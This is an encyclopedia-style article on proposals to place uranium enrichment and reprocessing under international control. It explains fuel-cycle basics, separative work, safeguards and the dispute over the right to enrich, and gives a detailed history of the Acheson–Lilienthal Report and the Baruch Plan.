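# Proposals to put the sensitive nuclear fuel cycle under international control

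## The nuclear fuel cycle and the ways to internationalize it

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel, use the fuel to generate electricity, and then store or recycle it. Two of those steps, uranium enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce the material for a nuclear weapon. Since 1946, governments and independent experts have proposed taking these two steps out of national control. Some wanted an international body to own and run the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Others suggested joint companies, shared stores of material, or guaranteed fuel for countries that build no such plants of their own. Most proposals failed, but a few led to companies and fuel stocks that exist today. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, Andrews and Holt, 2011), a review for the US Congress, judged most proposals of the 2000s to be variations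 on schemes thirty or more years old.

### From mine to used fuel

Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia supply about two thirds of the world's uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. Mills refine the ore into uranium oxide powder, or "yellowcake". Conversion plants turn the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which, when warmed, becomes the gas that enrichment plants need.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Most power reactors need fuel with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, today usually by spinning a gaseous uranium compound in centrifuges, which separate it into one stream richer in uranium-235 and another poorer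 in it. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is classed as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20 per cent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is LEU, according to the US Department of Energy.

A fabrication plant makes the LEU into fuel rods, which spend several years in a reactor. During that time some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, so the used fuel holds plutonium, leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. The operator can store this fuel and eventually bury it, or a reprocessing plant can chemically separate the plutonium and uranium for use in new fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that it stays peaceful. Its *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2010) calls the cycle "open" without reprocessing and "closed" with it.

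A nuclear bomb needs fissile material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, chiefly plutonium or concentrated uranium-235. Collecting enough of it is the hardest step for a state that wants a weapon, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021). Enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make up the sensitive fuel cycle, can produce this material in usable form, while mines, conversion plants and ordinary power reactors do not. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the Princeton researcher Glaser (2009) therefore treats enrichment and reprocessing as the major technical barriers to a weapon. Neither kind of plant can be limited to peaceful use by its design. The centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium (LEU) for a power station can also make highly enriched uranium (HEU), and plutonium from a reprocessing plant can go into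 fuel rods or warheads. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from the used fuel of a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Measuring enrichment

Engineers measure an enrichment plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU). One SWU equals 1 kilogram of separative work, according to Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021). The kilogram here measures effort, not the weight of uranium, and the SWU is not a unit of energy. MIT's class note *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the industry uses the unit because separative work is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal plant, and hence to the energy and capital required.

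Let F be the mass of natural uranium that goes in (the feed), P the mass of enriched uranium that comes out (the product) and W the mass of the depleted remainder (the tails). Let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears along the way, so two balances hold:

F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

Solving them gives the feed per kilogram of product:

F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

The separative work is then

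SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* calls V the value function. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches purity in either one. The formula subtracts the value of the unsorted feed from the value of the two sorted streams.

Making 1 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), with tails of 0.25 per cent, requires (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25), or about 9.2 kg of feed, of which 8.2 kg leaves as tails. The three terms of the formula are then 2.78 + 48.98 − 44.89, or about 6.9 SWU. The operator can vary the uranium-235 content of the tails. Extracting more uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed saves uranium but takes more separative work.

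A plant that has enriched uranium for reactor fuel has already done much of the work needed to make bomb material, because the later stages of enrichment have less and less uranium-238 to remove, as Down To Earth's *What is uranium enrichment and how is it used for nuclear bombs* explains.

### Inspection and its limits

Governments have mostly relied on inspection to keep the sensitive fuel cycle peaceful. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons through accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards. A state declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

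For two decades inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and seldom whether it was complete. Lawrence Scheinman, who advised an IAEA expert group on the fuel cycle in 2004 and 2005, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Equal Opportunity* that this changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq turned out to have an extensive undeclared weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt. Those that do also report fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material, their uranium mines and their plans for the next ten years, and they open more sites to inspectors.

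Even with these powers, inspectors have trouble finding an undeclared centrifuge plant. At a declared plant, the records can be in order until the owner decides to make weapons material. Safeguards, Scheinman writes, "can verify observable use, but not intentions". A government could build a plant lawfully, expel the inspectors, leave the NPT and start making HEU, a sequence specialists call breakout. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned in the early 2000s that most experts believed a state with a complete fuel cycle could produce a weapon within months of deciding to break out.

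How much this counts against inspection depends on what inspection is expected to do. The expert group that ElBaradei appointed held, in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), that well-applied safeguards had been the most efficient way to detect and deter proliferation. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, in effect argue that detection comes too late, because a country that makes nuclear fuel can have bombs within weeks or months, which leaves little time to stop it. Both can be right, since fear of discovery may restrain a government that wants to stay in the treaty but not one that has decided to leave.

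Safeguards send inspectors to a plant that a government controls, whereas internationalization changes who owns the plant, who works in it, or whether a country needs one at all. Shared plants still need safeguards. A multinational staff makes secret diversion harder, but its members may take the technology back to their own countries.

### Four forms of internationalization

The most demanding form is international ownership and operation, in which a world body owns the enrichment and reprocessing plants and runs them with its own employees. All states give up the sensitive fuel cycle entirely, including those that already have it. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, written for the US government, proposed such a body, called the Atomic Development Authority, and the Baruch Plan took the idea to the United Nations later that year. The report proposed leaving safer activities to states,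 partly by relying on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope so that it can fuel a reactor but can't readily be used in a bomb.

Under an international store, states keep their plants but deposit fissile material with a custodian, which releases it for peaceful purposes. States can no longer draw on those stocks as they please, but they can keep producing more, so the protection covers only what they have deposited. President Eisenhower proposed a plan of this kind in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. Diplomats revived the idea for plutonium in the late 1970s, in the talks on International Plutonium Storage.

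In a multinational company, several governments or their firms jointly own a plant, divide its output and supervise it under an agreement. No partner can decide alone what the plant makes or who receives it, and each may also promise not to build a rival plant at home. The state where the plant stands keeps a physical advantage over the others, since it could seize the site. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German partners, has enriched uranium this way since the 1970s. Eurodif enriched uranium in France and sent the product to the partners that had helped pay for the plant. This is close to what later writers call a black-box arrangement, in which partners own or use a plant without access to its technology. Eurochemic applied joint ownership to reprocessing. Most of the consortium proposals for Iran, and the fuel cycle centres proposed between 2003 and 2011, also fall into this category.

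An assurance of supply, whether a guarantee or a reserve of fuel, leaves every existing plant with its present owner. Suppliers, governments or the IAEA promise fuel to a country whose normal supplier has cut it off for political reasons, and they may back the promise with a physical stock, as the IAEA does with its LEU bank in Kazakhstan. Plant owners give up some money, material or spare capacity, but customers may give up much more, depending on the terms. Some of the schemes that Nikitin and colleagues reviewed required customers to formally renounce enrichment and reprocessing, others relied on a tacit understanding, and others imposed no restriction.

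The IAEA uses the term "multilateral nuclear approaches" for shared ownership, shared operation and fuel guarantees. These approaches differ in how far they limit national control and in which states have to give something up. International ownership takes plants away from the powers that have them. A fuel guarantee tied to renunciation requires no comparable sacrifice from those powers, but restricts states that have yet to build plants. Suppliers can therefore offer it far more easily, though customers are also much more likely to resent it. Scheinman reports that many members of the 2004–2005 expert group warned that any arrangement that looked unfair could put the whole non-proliferation regime at risk. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to assure fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, some governments suspected an attempt to take away a right they held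 under the NPT.

### Article IV and the right to enrich

That right comes from Article IV of the treaty. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of every party to pursue peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided it complies with Articles I and II, which forbid the spread and acquisition of nuclear weapons. Its second paragraph commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

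Iran reads the NPT's right to nuclear energy as covering both enrichment and reprocessing. Its ambassador told the treaty's Review Conference in New York in April 2026 that states have an inherent right to a full national fuel cycle (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, 2026). The Non-Aligned parties hold that each state has the sovereign right to set its own fuel cycle policy, within its treaty obligations, according to an article by Pandey (2026) on the conference. The British delegate answered in committee that the NPT confers no standalone right to enrich or reprocess, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). The American representative went further and called Iran's right "imaginary", according to a commentary published by Energy Central.

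The negotiating record of the 1960s does not fully support either side. Several countries proposed amendments that would have named the fuel cycle in the treaty, and Sokolski and Squassoni take the failure of those amendments as evidence that no right to the fuel cycle exists. Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, agrees in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) that the treaty contains no explicit right to any particular technology. He adds that the United States, which drafted the text jointly with the Soviet Union, told other negotiators that enrichment under safeguards was not prohibited, and that the Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. Later practice also suggests that it is allowed. Germany and the Netherlands, neither of which has nuclear weapons of its own, host Urenco plants, and Brazil has enriched small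 quantities for domestic use since 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

On this evidence, a party in good standing may enrich under safeguards, but no other state has to sell it the means to do so. The permission is also conditional. Iran's delegate told the same committee that the right is subject to no conditions, but this is hard to reconcile with the sentence he relied on, which refers to Articles I and II. His claim that the treaty sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment is better supported. Sokolski and Squassoni's argument about late detection supports changing the rule but does not show that the treaty already forbids enrichment.

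The Review Conference settled none of this and closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the collapse largely to a sentence declaring that Iran may never seek nuclear weapons. In December, Iran's mission in Vienna was still contesting the limits of the right to enrich, this time denying that any binding instrument caps enrichment at 3 per cent, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

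The IAEA expert group recognized in 2005 that a binding rule confining enrichment and reprocessing to shared plants would change the scope of Article IV. It thought that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to every country and the nuclear powers took further steps towards disarmament. Without a binding rule, the sponsors of a shared plant or a fuel bank have to persuade governments to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, or to do them jointly, even though the treaty lets each country do them alone.

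## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946: international ownership of dangerous activities

At the start of 1946 the United Nations was about to create an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a plan to present to it. On 7 January Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee of five, chaired by Under Secretary Dean Acheson, to study the controls and safeguards the country would need. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen American wartime science; the lawyer John McCloy; and General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs.

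The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer was its primary author, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory.

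The consultants first met on 23 January, toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and finished on 16 March. They recall in the introduction to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that they at first expected only to list alternatives, without recommending any, but they ended up agreeing on the essentials of a single plan. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy.

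### Why inspection would not be enough

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejects a treaty under which states would renounce atomic weapons, keep their peaceful nuclear industries and admit inspectors. Most early ideas for controlling the bomb began with such a treaty, and the consultants began there too. The report's opening section argues that peaceful and military nuclear work follow the same path for much of the way, so a state's neighbours have only its word that it will stop short of a bomb. Each government then has grounds to suspect the others, and this suspicion is itself a motive to start secret work.

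The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that international control could not rely mainly on inspectors. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and understand each plant as well as its operators did, because they could not search intelligently for a device whose principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant at the time, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Americans would resent this as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want the job, because it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

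The consultants therefore proposed to remove the rivalry by giving all the dangerous work to the Atomic Development Authority and prohibiting states from doing it. Inspectors would still be necessary, but their job would be much simpler because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation from the day it opened. They would not have to determine what the ore was for, as they would under a treaty that permitted peaceful mining. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls an unauthorized mine a "red light".

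The Acheson–Lilienthal Report applied the same rule to plutonium reactors and enrichment plants: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

 

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in its chapter on the Authority's functions, claimed that a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too vast to conceal, even if some individual mines or plants stayed hidden. That was reasonable when an enrichment plant was as big as the one at Oak Ridge. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be huge and use a great deal of electricity, but added that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuge plants have since proved much easier to hide. The report's ban on national enrichment plants would still make any discovered plant an unmistakable violation, but it gives no warning of a plant that nobody has found.

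*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, points out that today's reliance on inspection is close to the arrangement the consultants rejected. The consultants expected national rivalry to destroy any such arrangement from the outset. That prediction was too strong, since the NPT has lasted for decades, but most of the treaty's members own no enrichment or reprocessing plant and so have never tested the prediction. The consultants' underlying worry, that a government could use a lawful plant to make weapons, is today's problem of breakout.

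The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also insisted that the controlling body should develop atomic energy as well as police it. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology and fail to recognize new dangers. The report expected such an agency to recruit badly too, since policing alone might attract the kind of man who had once joined the prohibition squads, whereas a growing field would draw able young people, as the airlines had.

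### The line between safe and dangerous

Because the Authority was to take over only the dangerous work, the consultants had to define which work was dangerous. They started from three problems that any bomb-maker must solve: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. They called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. This definition included uranium mining, even though a mine is several difficult steps away from a bomb, but excluded work with amounts of material too small to matter for weapons.

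On this basis the Acheson–Lilienthal Report sets out seven classes of activity.

| Activity | Class | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Safe | Anyone |
| 2. Running small reactors on denatured fuel, for research or to make radioactive materials | Safe | States and private bodies, under licence |
| 3. Generating power in large reactors that burn denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | States and private bodies, under licence and supervision |
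| 4. Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| 5. Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| 6. Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | The Authority |
| 7. Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority |

Thorium is on the list because a reactor can convert it into another fissile form of uranium.

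The third class mattered most commercially and was the hardest to defend. The consultants pictured a power reactor that burned denatured fuel and contained no additional uranium or thorium that it could turn into more fissile material. To make bombs from it, a government would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that this might take "some two or three years" and would yield only a few weapons.

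These reactors needed dangerous ones to make their fuel. The consultants estimated that for each kilowatt generated by a safe reactor, a dangerous reactor would have to generate about one as well. The Authority would therefore own roughly half of the world's atomic power, and the other half would be open to competition. Today's power reactors fit the third class poorly because they make plutonium as they run.

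### Denaturing: the claim and the evidence

The safe classes depended on denaturing, which meant adding an isotope to make the material unsuitable for explosives. The consultants wrote that this would work for both uranium-235 and plutonium, and that no method then known could make an effective explosive from the mixture without first removing the added isotope. Since the isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, removing it would require a complex plant, though one smaller than Oak Ridge. The consultants doubted that there was a way around this, but conceded that it did not appear impossible in principle.

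The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could not explain how denaturing worked because of secrecy, and the press gave the idea a lot of attention. *Time* magazine called the sentence on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Groves then convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to clarify the matter. Twelve of them, including Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and two of the consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April.

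The signatories denied that the report had proposed relying on denaturing alone, which would not be safe. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or some months if a plant already existed. They warned in the State Department release that it would be unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that in some cases denaturing would make a weapon much less effective without ruling it out. They presented these points as corrections of public misunderstanding, but the last one also qualified the report, which had called denatured material unusable by any known method.

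The scientists did not say which materials they meant. Later evidence shows quite clearly that uranium and plutonium differ in how well they can be denatured. Histories that dismiss all denaturing as impossible overlook this difference.

For uranium the denaturant is uranium-238, and diluting with it is an effective barrier to weapons use. Governments treat uranium as directly usable in weapons only if it is enriched to 20 per cent or more, the HEU threshold, which is well above the enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel. Experts disagree about the enrichment level at which uranium becomes usable in weapons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in the journal *Science* that the practical limit is below 20 per cent, which matters because many proposed small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. The American Nuclear Society disputed the article in its *Open letter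 to Science* (2024). In January 2025 the head of the US nuclear security agency said that the agency was finalizing plans for a National Academies study of the risk, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

Enrichment reverses the dilution, so the safety of denatured uranium depends on control over enrichment plants. In theory, the consultants' scheme provided that control by giving the Authority every enrichment plant.

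For plutonium, the denaturants are heavier isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, that build up in a power reactor's fuel. They do little to prevent the plutonium's use in weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient than others. A government that diverted denatured plutonium would not need to remove the denaturant to make a weapon.

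This undermines the estimate of two or three years. For uranium fuel, the estimate may hold in a country with no enrichment plant, but not in one where a plant is already running. For plutonium fuel, one of the slowest steps is no longer needed. By the consultants' own test, a large power reactor burning plutonium would have to be reclassified from safe to dangerous.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to need correcting. It said the line "will not stay fixed" and that an agency would deserve confidence only if it could keep re-examining it. The report was less definite about whether the Authority could move the line by itself or would need the approval of governments or the Security Council. It also left open how the Authority could take an activity out of national hands once it had proved dangerous, since a country might by then have built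 an industry on it.

### What the Authority would own and license

The Authority's first task would be to control the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease every useful deposit, do all the mining and refining, hold the stocks and send geologists to look for new deposits. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report explains that the consultants started here because nobody could produce fissile material on a significant scale without uranium. They also believed that rich ores occurred in relatively few places. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was more abundant than the consultants had thought, and Summerscales notes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The scheme thus lost its earliest warning, but the case for owning enrichment and plutonium plants did not depend on scarce ore.

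The Authority would also build and run all enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and take over those the United States already had. It would do its own research, even on atomic explosives. The consultants defended this last power on safety grounds, arguing that the Authority had to be the first to know if a new material or method turned out to be dangerous.

Everything else would work through leases and licences. The Authority would keep title to all fissile material and lease it out only in denatured form. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, receive advice, and obtain a licence together with the fuel. For power reactors, the Authority might also inspect construction to make sure that the finished plant could not easily be converted to dangerous use. The lease would give the Authority's engineers a right of entry. They would visit partly to help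 the operators, and the consultants thought such visits would reveal more than a formal inspection.

The consultants foresaw no large inspection force except for raw materials. If the Authority suspected secret work at a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to open the site. The consultants admitted that this raised "a host of questions", and they did not say what would follow if the government refused.

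### Objections to a world monopoly

The consultants argued against giving an international body control of everything nuclear. Such a monopoly would disrupt American industry, they wrote, and its restrictions would irritate people until they stopped supporting the security measures behind it. It would also produce, to a lesser degree, the friction and deceit that they expected from inspection. They proposed confining the monopoly to the four dangerous classes of activity. Universities and companies would be free to compete in the rest, and their scientists would keep the Authority's own staff from becoming insular.

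Mining executives told the American delegation to the United Nations that international management of mines would disrupt wages and be very hard to carry out with staff of many nationalities. The consultants had already listed some practical difficulties, such as how to compensate owners and which mines to work when the world did not need them all. They believed that negotiators could find answers, but offered few of their own.

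Some might call the plan too idealistic or too radical. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report answered the second charge by saying that such terms "apply with peculiar fitness to the atomic bomb", and it challenged doubters to name a tolerable alternative. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old approaches were adequate, but it does not show that other governments would accept the plan. The report expressly left that question to the negotiations.

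The consultants told Americans who wished to keep the bomb to themselves that the monopoly could not last, because the basic science was known throughout the world and the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. They argued that international control would only speed up its loss. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, sooner than the low end of that range.

### The strategic balance of plants

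The consultants accepted that the Authority could never defend its dangerous plants against seizure by the countries where they stood. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, under a plan written into the Authority's charter, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. If one country did seize them, the others could take over the plants on theirs.

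The Acheson–Lilienthal Report combines this "strategic balance" with measures to slow any government that broke the agreement. The Authority would keep stocks small, denature them where it could, and choose plant designs that were hard to misuse. The consultants estimated that after a seizure, a country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, which would give other governments time to respond.

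Maintaining the balance would reduce efficiency. The dangerous reactors would also generate electricity, so countries short of coal or water power would want them most, but the Authority would have to put security first when deciding where to place them. A host country could choose the site within its borders and decide how to distribute the power. Safe power plants could go to the highest bidders.

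The plan also had a security drawback. To reassure countries that feared the United States, the Authority would build bomb-capable plants in places that had none. According to Nuclear Policy 101, if a country broke the agreement, threatened states would use the plants in their own region to arm themselves, and others would be expected to go to war with the violator. Deterrence would thus depend on the ability to build bombs quickly instead of on finished bombs. This would have protected host countries much more than countries with no plant, and even hosts with equivalent plants would not all have been equally skilled at using them.

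### The transition

In 1946 the United States had all of the bombs and most of the knowledge, so the plan also had to address the order in which countries would disclose information, disarm and accept control. The consultants were firm only that the Authority had to gain control of raw materials before doing anything else of consequence. Production plants and work on explosives would follow, on a timetable for governments to negotiate.

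Acheson's committee described four stages of disclosure in its cover letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues. The United States would first release what other governments needed to judge the plan. It would then release most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and finally details of how to build the bomb when the Authority took over research on explosives. The committee estimated that the first release could shorten a capable country's five-year weapons programme by as much as a year.

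The United States could go on making bombs in the meantime. The plan required it to stop at some point, but the committee left the timing to the American government. If the plan broke down along the way, the United States would still have plants on its own territory and would be, according to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

That assurance, meant for American readers, described what a Soviet reader had to fear. During the transition, other countries would open their uranium deposits to an international body while the United States kept its bombs, with no date for giving them up. The strategic balance would not protect those countries until it was in place. The consultants left the timing to the diplomats because they held that it could decide whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. Timing became one of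 the main points of dispute after Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a stricter version of the plan in June 1946.

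## The Baruch Plan and its rejection by the Soviet Union

On 18 March 1946 President Truman named Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission consisted of Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, that the administration chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him with the country's security.

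Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and he obtained assurances from Truman and Byrnes that his own views would count. He drew his advisers mostly from banking and business. The consultants who had written the report declined to work under him, partly to stay free to oppose him. On 14 June he opened the Commission's first meeting by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

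### What Baruch changed

The speech, reprinted in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the core of the consultants' design, which put an international authority in charge of all dangerous activities.

Baruch's largest addition was "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment. He listed five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb; illegally possessing or separating bomb material; seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed; wilfully interfering with the Authority's work; and running a dangerous project without its licence. The consultants had proposed no penalties. Wu reports that they expected a serious violation to lead to war, but thought it was not for technical advisers to say how governments should organize one. Baruch thought the warning time under their plan, about a year, was too short. He told the Commission that a government that seized a plant might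 have a bomb within twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

When Baruch's team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, both groups unanimously opposed sanctions as politically unworkable at the time. Truman approved them anyway. Wu suggests that the sanctions may have consoled Baruch after Byrnes refused to let him negotiate the abolition of all weapons.

Punishment could not be guaranteed under the rules of the Security Council, because the UN Charter allowed any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to veto enforcement action, even against itself. Baruch proposed to remove the veto only over punishment for atomic violations.

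Baruch also reduced the Authority's role in mining. John Hancock, one of his advisers, argued that a country would never accept international ownership of a mine that produced uranium as a by-product of a more important mineral. Baruch therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vague word that left room for private and national mines under licence. An American memorandum in July added that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium these mines produced. The Authority's smaller role pleased mine owners but made the plan depend more on inspectors, who would have to check that lawful mines were not diverting ore. Acheson warned Hancock that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, but Hancock disagreed.

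*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the early attempts at nuclear control, also lists an early survey of raw materials among the features that made Baruch's plan harder on Moscow. The consultants had put raw materials first too, but in their plan the Authority would take over the deposits as well as map them. Baruch said governments could make fair plans for mining and distribution only after everyone knew where the ore was. Countries would thus have to reveal their deposits before knowing what they would get in return.

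### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June without discussing Baruch's plan in detail. He read out a draft treaty, which the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) summarized in a cable that evening. Governments would promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid anyone to make or keep them, and to destroy all existing stocks within three months. Each would also pass laws to punish violators, and any violation would be considered a crime against humanity.

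Gromyko proposed two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would study how to police production and what sanctions to apply. Control would therefore come after the ban on atomic weapons, in a form he left open. He insisted that the great powers keep their veto.

Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported Baruch's approach. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands listed earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoned wells and explosive projectiles, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand press report in Papers Past. Gromyko later cited the ban on poison gas as a better precedent, arguing in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that if civilized nations could outlaw gas, they could outlaw a weapon still more dangerous to civilians. The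 comparison was weaker than he supposed, because the 1925 ban covered only the use of gas and many governments had kept stocks, while the Americans wanted assurance that nobody had any bombs.

### The veto

The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the United Nations and relied on the veto for protection. Gromyko said in July that it would be wrong, "and perhaps fatal", to undermine the unanimity of the great powers. He also argued that Baruch's proposal contradicted the Charter. The American delegation replied that it did not, because governments would freely accept the exception to the veto when they signed the treaty.

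The United States had itself insisted on a veto when it helped draft the Charter in 1945, because the administration would not let an international body order American troops into battle without its consent. Wu attributes the change of position partly to the destructive power of the bomb and partly to distrust of Moscow, which had used its veto often in the Council's first months.

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked Baruch's proposal on the veto on 20 June. He argued that once Moscow had ratified a treaty, it could not veto the controls in it, and that if Moscow broke the treaty, no voting rule would settle what happened next. He compared this to the American Constitution, which has no provision for what to do when a state secedes. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, took the same view in a letter to Truman on 23 July. He called the veto question "irrelevant" and said that it "should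 never have been raised", according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

This argument is strong for an open breach by a great power, but the veto could still have mattered earlier in a crisis. The Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a government that had seized a plant on its own soil would not yet have attacked anyone. Without a Council vote, a war to recover the plant would have had a doubtful legal basis, and smaller countries might have stayed out.

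In its third memorandum, of 12 July, the American delegation suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. This could have given Baruch much of what he wanted without changing the veto. The Canadian delegate agreed with Baruch about the veto but had already advised the Commission not to worry too much about procedure at that stage. Baruch refused to postpone the question, which gave Gromyko a reason to reject the plan that had little to do with nuclear plants.

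### Who would judge and who would punish

Under the American proposals, the Authority would find and report violations, and the Security Council would decide how to respond to the serious ones. Without the permanent members' veto, seven of the Council's eleven votes would have been enough for a decision under the Charter's ordinary rule. The Council could also enforce the Authority's rulings on minor matters, where the veto already did not apply.

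Baruch left the penalties to negotiation, saying only that they should be as serious "as the nations may wish". He mentioned that the United Nations could try individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his proposals included the possibility of atomic attack on a violator. Baruch did not say this in his speech, although the United States would still have had bombs until the plan's last stage.

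One of the consultants, quoted by Wu, had earlier imagined how a violation might go. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and seize its plant. The other members receive no satisfactory explanation and declare war. They fight with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first, because the ruler still needs about a year to produce an atomic weapon. Such a response might have worked against Ruritania, but against the Soviet Union it would have meant another world war. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz told Baruch they doubted sanctions would be effective or acceptable.

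Gromyko's draft relied on national courts, which might convict a private smuggler but would be useless against the government that appointed their judges. On 31 July he complained that critics had misread him. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed committee that Moscow also expected the Security Council to act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary.

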